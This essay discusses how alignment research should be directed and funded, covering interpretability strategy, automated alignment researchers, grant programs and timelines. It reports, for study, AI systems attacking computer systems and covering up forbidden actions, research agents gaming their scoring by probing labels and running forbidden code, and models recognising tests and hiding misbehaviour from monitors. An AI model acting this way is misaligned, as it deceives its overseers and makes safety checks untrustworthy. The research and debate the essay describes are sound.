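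DeepMind's team had emphasized disappointing progress. Lindsey also thought a complete account of a model had proved difficult, but he gave a good deal of weight to how urgently the research was needed. Developers often watch for trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needed to find out why.

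Anthropic directed its researchers more closely because it needed better safety tools soon, whether or not the science was ready. Its reason differed from those in the model by Aghion and colleagues, where a product is near, and in the training of large models, where small experiments had become reliable guides. It was similar to Bush's reason for ranking the atomic bomb above advanced rockets. Choosing problems this way is sensible under a deadline. But while Bush could leave the rockets for later, a company that keeps building more capable systems may still need the deeper understanding its researchers have postponed.

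The two changes in direction are also weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be, because the teams follow each other's work closely and Lindsey commented on DeepMind's post before DeepMind published it. Nobody can observe what either group would have discovered under its old plan, either.

Some of the team's recent research serves both aims. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) improved a tool called the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. For instance, if a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" even though the model never writes the word. The lens could help monitor unwritten reasoning within months, and it also shows something about how models think. Stokes would have classed this research with Pasteur's work on microbes.

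### Ngo's objection

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to DeepMind's reasoning. Nanda and colleagues had written that they wanted their work to pay off within about ten years and particularly valued results within two to five. Ngo expected this kind of planning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, then trying to do so before inventing them, and finally considering only plans they thought would work within ten years.

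Ngo's argument is close to Polanyi's about relativity and has the same weakness, which is that people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. Both could also check their ideas against plenty of existing evidence, such as the motion of the Moon or the distribution of species, and neither had reason to think that a correct theory would be useless if it came 20 years late. Ngo is probably right that nobody could have planned their discoveries, but alignment researchers may have to work without either advantage.

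In the same comment, Ngo complained more broadly that much of the safety field had stopped even trying to solve alignment and was mainly producing material to persuade politicians. He later clarified that he mainly meant other work, and that he considered DeepMind's more principled, though he feared it might drift the same way.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed, writing that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that several current methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could make the difference between a catastrophe and no catastrophe. Shah is not neutral, since Nanda and colleagues credit him with helping to shape their views. Ngo replied that he objected less to small steps than to an engineering approach, which tries to fix misbehavior without learning anything fundamental about intelligence. Shah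 answered that this definition of engineering would include a lot of what most people call science.

This argument about words reflects a real disagreement about measurability. Ngo wants research that would let people know in advance that it had worked. Shah thinks current methods could prevent a disaster even if nobody can be sure beforehand. If Ngo's standard is necessary, researchers will need a theory, because a new system may differ in the way that matters from every model they have tested. If it isn't, they can reasonably keep adding partial safeguards. Sonnet 4.5 complicates both positions, because Lindsey's team repaired a broken test without any deep theory, but the company had been relying on that test until a model learned to recognize it.

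Another participant questioned whether curiosity is safe, since researchers following their curiosity had helped create powerful AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field later set this aside to improve scores that were easier to read. The ImageNet contest fits his description fairly well, since its results showed which method worked better but not why neural networks work.

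Nanda and colleagues had expected Ngo's main objection and answered it in the post. They think the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They want some researchers to continue with it, but suspect that too many already do because researchers enjoy it most. They argue that one more person would probably do more good on a practical problem. They add that the hard part of research is telling which ideas are great, and that perseverance doesn't help with that.

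Nanda and colleagues' advice about which work one more person should do depends on how many people are already doing each kind, which they admit they find hard to judge. Since they wrote, Anthropic's team has also begun concentrating on near-term results, so the argument for moving another researcher in that direction is weaker than it was in 2025.

### When the proxy becomes the target

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* instead criticizes the proxy tasks themselves. It points out that studying a network's insides takes extra effort, yet interpretability methods have to compete on the same scores as methods that look only at what a model writes. The work that wins this competition survives, but it may not be the work that produced any understanding. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the same result when researchers get no credit for understanding.

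Because of Goodhart's law, Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does. They also note that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by requiring researchers to predict how a change inside a network will affect its behavior. This is a good answer where such predictions are possible. Removing practical tasks wouldn't free the field from misleading scores, since DeepMind's team was trying to reduce reconstruction error before it adopted such tasks.

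Their answer is less complete about what the separate successes would add up to. A critic raises this in *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* Fully understanding a network might provide a guarantee, such as certainty that a system is honestly reporting its beliefs, and the critic sees nothing of comparable importance that the pragmatic approach would achieve. Shah's reply to Ngo applies here too, because many partial safeguards could greatly reduce the danger without any guarantee. But somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

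Anthropic already faces this problem with some of its newest tools, which translate a network's activity into ordinary text. The company bases some of its monitors on them, though Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such a tool can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given explanation. To find out how often the tools invent thoughts, researchers need another way of knowing what the model was thinking. They can come close with a model they have given a secret goal, but they have no equally good check for the models people actually use.

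## Organizing alignment research when progress is hard to verify

Every way of organizing alignment research requires someone to judge the work, whether a program director, a grant panel or a colleague deciding what to build on. John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that these judgments have filled the field with people working on easy problems instead of the ones that could determine whether humanity survives.

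### Rewards for visible results

Wentworth imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and finishes with a small but tangible result. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders continue to pay him, although nobody can easily tell whether his result makes anyone safer.

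This kind of selection can change a field quickly, even if nobody changes their mind about which problem matters. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 10 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second have results to show, and a funder renews only those who do. After two annual reviews, one person is left on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one. If the funder instead held a single review after two years, 19 would remain on the hard problem and 96 on the easy one.

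The argument counts against both free choice and missions. Alice and Bob picked their own problems, so letting researchers choose did not protect work on the hard problem. But a director who could measure progress no better would also have kept Bob and lost Alice. Wentworth adds that the head of an AI company who hears two theories of the danger will tend to adopt the one that lets the company keep building. This is a reason to distrust missions that companies set for themselves.

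Longer grants would solve only part of the problem. Wentworth's third character, Carol, realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders how anyone could manage without those sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier within seconds, before any reviewer has seen her work. A funder could counter that habit by naming the hard problem and refusing to pay for an easier substitute. This part of the argument therefore supports giving funders more control over problem choice, along with a longer review horizon.

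Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community largely separate from the current one. He bases this on his impression that such people can find ways to approach problems that others get stuck on. He also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, though he concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones. The selection he describes is very plausible, but he doesn't show how much damage it has done.

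### What people can check

Some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished three kinds. In the easiest to judge, researchers try to improve a measurement, such as how often a model deceives people on a fixed set of questions. The second kind resembles ordinary experimental science, where people dispute what a result means but can run another experiment to find out. The third, conceptual research, includes theories of what an agent is, accounts of how AI could go wrong, and overall arguments that a system is safe. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, without an experiment to settle who is right. Carlsmith considers people's record at this fairly weak, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and futurism suggest.

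A question can move from one kind to another. The possibility that AI systems might deceive their trainers was theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test some of the ideas behind it in experiments.

Carlsmith wants to hand the experimental work to AI systems first. Large numbers of them could then test and improve the methods people use to judge conceptual work, for instance by measuring whether a debate between AI systems helps a listener spot a bad argument. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He expects companies to work hard on evaluating automated research anyway, because they will want to use it in fields such as biology, but he worries that they could find solutions too late.

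He also separates judging a piece of research from judging the process behind it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. Howard Hughes relied on this kind of judgment when it funded people instead of projects. Such judgments are harder to make about an AI system, because people have less evidence that it is honestly trying to get the answer right.

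Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could lead people to release a dangerous system by mistake, even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might put a test for secret scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

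Even sound papers can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give a reason to think a model is safe, and each reason has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. If the reasons all depend on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in five. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but a mistake in alignment may not become clear until it causes a catastrophe.

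Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses. Their reasons for expecting agents to be worse are mostly arguments rather than measurements, so their case is itself conceptual research.

### AI agents working toward a score

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested automated research on problems with a numerical score to improve. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* the results of giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model guided only by a weak model's answers, which Burns and colleagues had studied for Superalignment.

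A method's score was the share of the performance gap between the weak and strong models that it closed. If the weak model gets 60 percent of the answers right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75 percent scores 0.75. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

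The agents had developed their methods on data about which chat responses people prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training systems, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, which is possible after a single attempt, but this test was the closest to actual use.

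The 0.97 should also be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others ran computer programs that they were supposed to judge without running them. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the cheating entries, but the agents responded to each patch by finding new tricks.

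In August, Chen and colleagues made the target harder to game. For each of ten failures, such as deception or flattery, their agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero. An ordinary average would give it 60 percent. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark secret.

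The gains carried over much better this time. The leading method for each failure also improved scores on the secret benchmark, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually helped in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system puts a model through difficult conversations. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

The comparison with human researchers overstates the agents' advantage. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals. But the agents' best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human one, and the human researchers had one try each while the agents made more than 150.

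Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, close to the 72 percent that Anthropic's full training achieved. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same kind of audit used to measure the 65 percent, so this is a weaker test than the secret benchmarks. Nobody has checked whether the improvements last through heavy training on other tasks or appear when a model is sure that nobody is testing it.

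These experiments also give some evidence about how closely to direct automated researchers. Wen and colleagues got faster progress when they started each agent in a different, loosely described direction. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, much like the free scientists in the staged model, who all prefer the same strategy. Fixed workflows and detailed lists of ideas made the agents do worse in preliminary runs. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and found little difference. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The two studies differ on how useful it is to start agents in different directions, but neither supports prescribing the agents' methods. The studies share two authors and a company, so their results are not fully independent.

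### A grant program and a list of deadlines

The largest funding program that lets researchers choose their approach is the Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute. In its first round, it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's page *The Alignment Project*. Roughly one in 13 of the more than 800 applications succeeded. Researchers can also get advice from the institute's scientists and access to computing power.

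The program sets the problem very broadly. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It lists narrower questions for people from different disciplines, but also invites proposals on other questions that serve either goal. This approach is much closer to the Air Force's open competitions than to its specified ones. The open competitions were more successful, but that is only weak evidence that the same approach will work for an unsolved problem.

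Long-term support is less certain. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. The program's website now describes a similar round in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't plan ten-year projects around such uncertain funding. Some of the money comes from AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which limits the program's independence as an alternative to company research. It is too early to judge what the projects have found.

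Anthropic uses shorter horizons for its own safety work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates, which the company calls "ambitious but achievable", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company also accepts that missing these goals would reflect badly on it. Anthropic says public deadlines help many departments work together. That is a good reason to set deadlines for securing computers or monitoring staff, where people know roughly what to build, but a weaker one for scientific questions. A company that expects embarrassment if it fails will also naturally prefer goals it can reach.

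Anthropic's main alignment goal, due on October 1, 2026, consisted largely of procedures, and a company can complete every one of them without learning whether its model is safe. Anthropic promised to check its training data against the document that describes how Claude should behave, and to test its safety assessments on models that it had deliberately made misaligned. It did much of this, though it tested the assessments less than it had intended, and the data check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. On October 19 it retired the goal so that it could think about "which goals are most effective for alignment". Admitting this uncertainty was better than setting another date just to have one.

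### Questions with a trusted test

Researchers with different methods accept the same test for some safety questions, such as whether an attacker can get past a classifier, a program that blocks a model from giving dangerous information. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records a promise from February 2026 to build, by January 1, 2027, an automated system that would find such weaknesses at least as well as all the outsiders the company paid to look for them. By October the system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, across eight questions about biological weapons and three versions of the classifier. It took a day or two, while the human search had taken weeks or months.

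For questions like this, the evidence favors a fixed problem, a deadline, frequent scoring and a free choice of method. This inference is fairly strong, since speech recognition, protein prediction and the proofs of 2026 all combined an accepted test with freedom to change methods. Nobody has compared this arrangement with a freer one in alignment research, but a funder risks little by setting the goal where a test can catch most mistakes. AI agents can do much of the work on such questions.

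The best objection is that the test covers less than people care about. Anthropic wanted to prepare for attackers with the resources of a state, but measured its system against participants in a bounty program. Success on the narrower target could also draw money away from problems that have no such target, as Wentworth would predict. This is a good reason for a funder to cap the share of a budget that goes to such targets, but not to run them more loosely.

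### Questions with only a proxy

Deception is a harder case because researchers can count a model's lies on a benchmark, but they want to know whether a more capable system will lie when it has a reason to and expects to get away with it. A funder should probably still set the problem and leave the method open, but use several different proxies and keep some of them secret. Researchers need quick results to learn from, but their jobs shouldn't depend on a single score. The people who build the tests and try to break them should have steady salaries and should not report to the people trying to pass them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate measured from unmeasured work also supports this.

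This inference is moderately strong. Chen and colleagues found that several benchmarks worked where one failed, and Wen and colleagues got no clear gain in real training from a method that had scored 0.78 in their experiment. The year DeepMind's team spent reducing reconstruction error also shows the risk of relying on a single convenient number. The advice about separate teams has less support, because it comes from a theory of pay that nobody has tested on alignment researchers.

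The most serious objection, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that all the proxies may fail together. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could behave well on the public benchmarks, the secret benchmark and the audit. More benchmarks of the same kind would then increase people's confidence without reducing the danger.

A funder can partly address this problem by paying for tests that would fail for different reasons. Lindsey's team found hidden misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the network's internal activity, after ordinary tests had found none. One such check is probably worth more than several more sets of test questions. Someone still has to judge how different two tests are, and Bowkis and colleagues are right that no score will settle that.

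### Questions with no agreed test

Researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether a system much smarter than its examiners has a hidden aim, or even on what evidence should convince the examiners. For such questions, the evidence weakly favors giving a small number of people long appointments, free choice of approach, and rare but serious reviews. Several funders should do this separately, because a single funder could easily back the wrong school of thought.

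It is less clear who should choose the problem. The history of unforeseen discoveries is a reason to let researchers choose, but Carol's retreat to easier work is a reason to have a funder name the hard question and hold people to it. Since experts disagree about which hard questions matter, different funders could name different ones and leave some places open to anyone with a better idea. This would also encourage people to attempt distant questions, as Carnehl and Schneider advocate.

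Funders who can't judge the research have to judge the researchers, probably by their record in fields where others can check results. This assumes, as does Wentworth's preference for physicists, that skill at checkable problems carries over to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is true of AI systems. It is somewhat safer to assume about people, though still unproven, because funders have long experience of how human researchers behave.

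The evidence for this arrangement comes from fields that eventually had good tests. Howard Hughes investigators produced more highly cited papers in biology, where experiments can settle many disputes. The small Canadian program on neural networks supported an unpopular idea until results in the ImageNet contest showed that it worked. A group working on the theory of alignment might never have such a contest, and might spend ten years on a mistake with no way of discovering it.

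That is also the best objection. Freedom helps people explore, but exploration also needs constraints, and novelty search did very badly when Lehman and Stanley opened the walls of the maze. A funder could reduce this risk by asking for progress toward a test rather than a solution. A researcher might show, for instance, that two rival theories predict different behavior in a model people can already study. A question's original researchers could also grade an agent's answer, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues. This can show whether the agent has good judgment, but only on questions that somebody has already answered. Until agents do well when graded this way, giving them questions with no agreed test would mainly produce more papers than anyone can evaluate.

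### How much time there is

Long appointments produce results late, and some of the people best placed to judge think little time is left. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, including those who develop AI, as soon as early 2027.

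Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thought the companies' alignment plans might work but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI systems became smarter than people. If he is right about the timing, the important decisions may be made before a scientist given a ten-year appointment today reaches the first serious review.

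Even so, short timelines don't make patient research worthless. Suppose a patient project takes eight years and has a 30 percent chance of an important result, while a quick one takes two years and has a 5 percent chance. If the critical moment comes in three years, only the quick project can help. If it comes after eight years, a funder could run four quick projects in a row, with about a 19 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The patient project is the better choice unless the funder thinks the early date is more than about 70 percent likely. These figures are invented, but they show why a funder can take the warnings very seriously and still support some long projects.

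The example overstates the case for patient work because the quick projects could build on one another. It also understates the value of an unfinished theory, which may still be useful to later researchers, including AI systems that could complete it much faster. A funder worried about time could ask long-term researchers to write up partial results and failed approaches clearly every year, without using those reports to decide who keeps a job. Urgency is a good reason to move most money toward questions with tests or decent proxies, but it doesn't make a question easier to judge. Setting a two-year deadline on a question that nobody knows how to test would mostly produce more work like Bob's.

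### Whether practical work speeds up AI

Working on current systems may have another drawback. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, accuses practical alignment researchers of having helped bring about the race they feared. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more common. Alignment researchers developed it as a step toward supervising more capable systems. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of one more than 100 times its size.

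OpenAI used the same technique in ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into the field. ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a project to let models search the internet. Some staff had justified WebGPT as a way to make models more honest. The essay describes a similar pattern at Anthropic and at DeepMind, where a safety researcher helped start the first large language model.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He also argued that holding the technique back would have hidden what models could do, so progress would have come later but more abruptly. The essay's author thinks the first reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, and finds the second too convenient because people can use it to defend speeding up almost anything.

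The author seems right that the technique made chatbots considerably more useful. But companies had strong commercial reasons to find something like it, so the chatbot boom would probably have happened without alignment researchers, only later. The author doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, and the same technique produced the models that researchers now use for most of their experiments.

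The charge supports neither side of the old dispute about planning. The researchers had a mission, but it was so broad that nearly any improvement to a language model could count toward it. A funder can narrow it by asking whether a company would pay for the same work just to improve its products. If so, grant money will usually do more good elsewhere, for example on better tests or on questions with no commercial use.

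Automated alignment researchers make this harder, because an agent that can invent a training method to reduce deception can probably invent one to improve coding. The essay predicts that work on such agents will speed up AI development more than its supporters think. The companies that own the computers will decide how much of the agents' effort goes to safety, and OpenAI set a poor precedent by breaking its promise to devote to alignment 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023.
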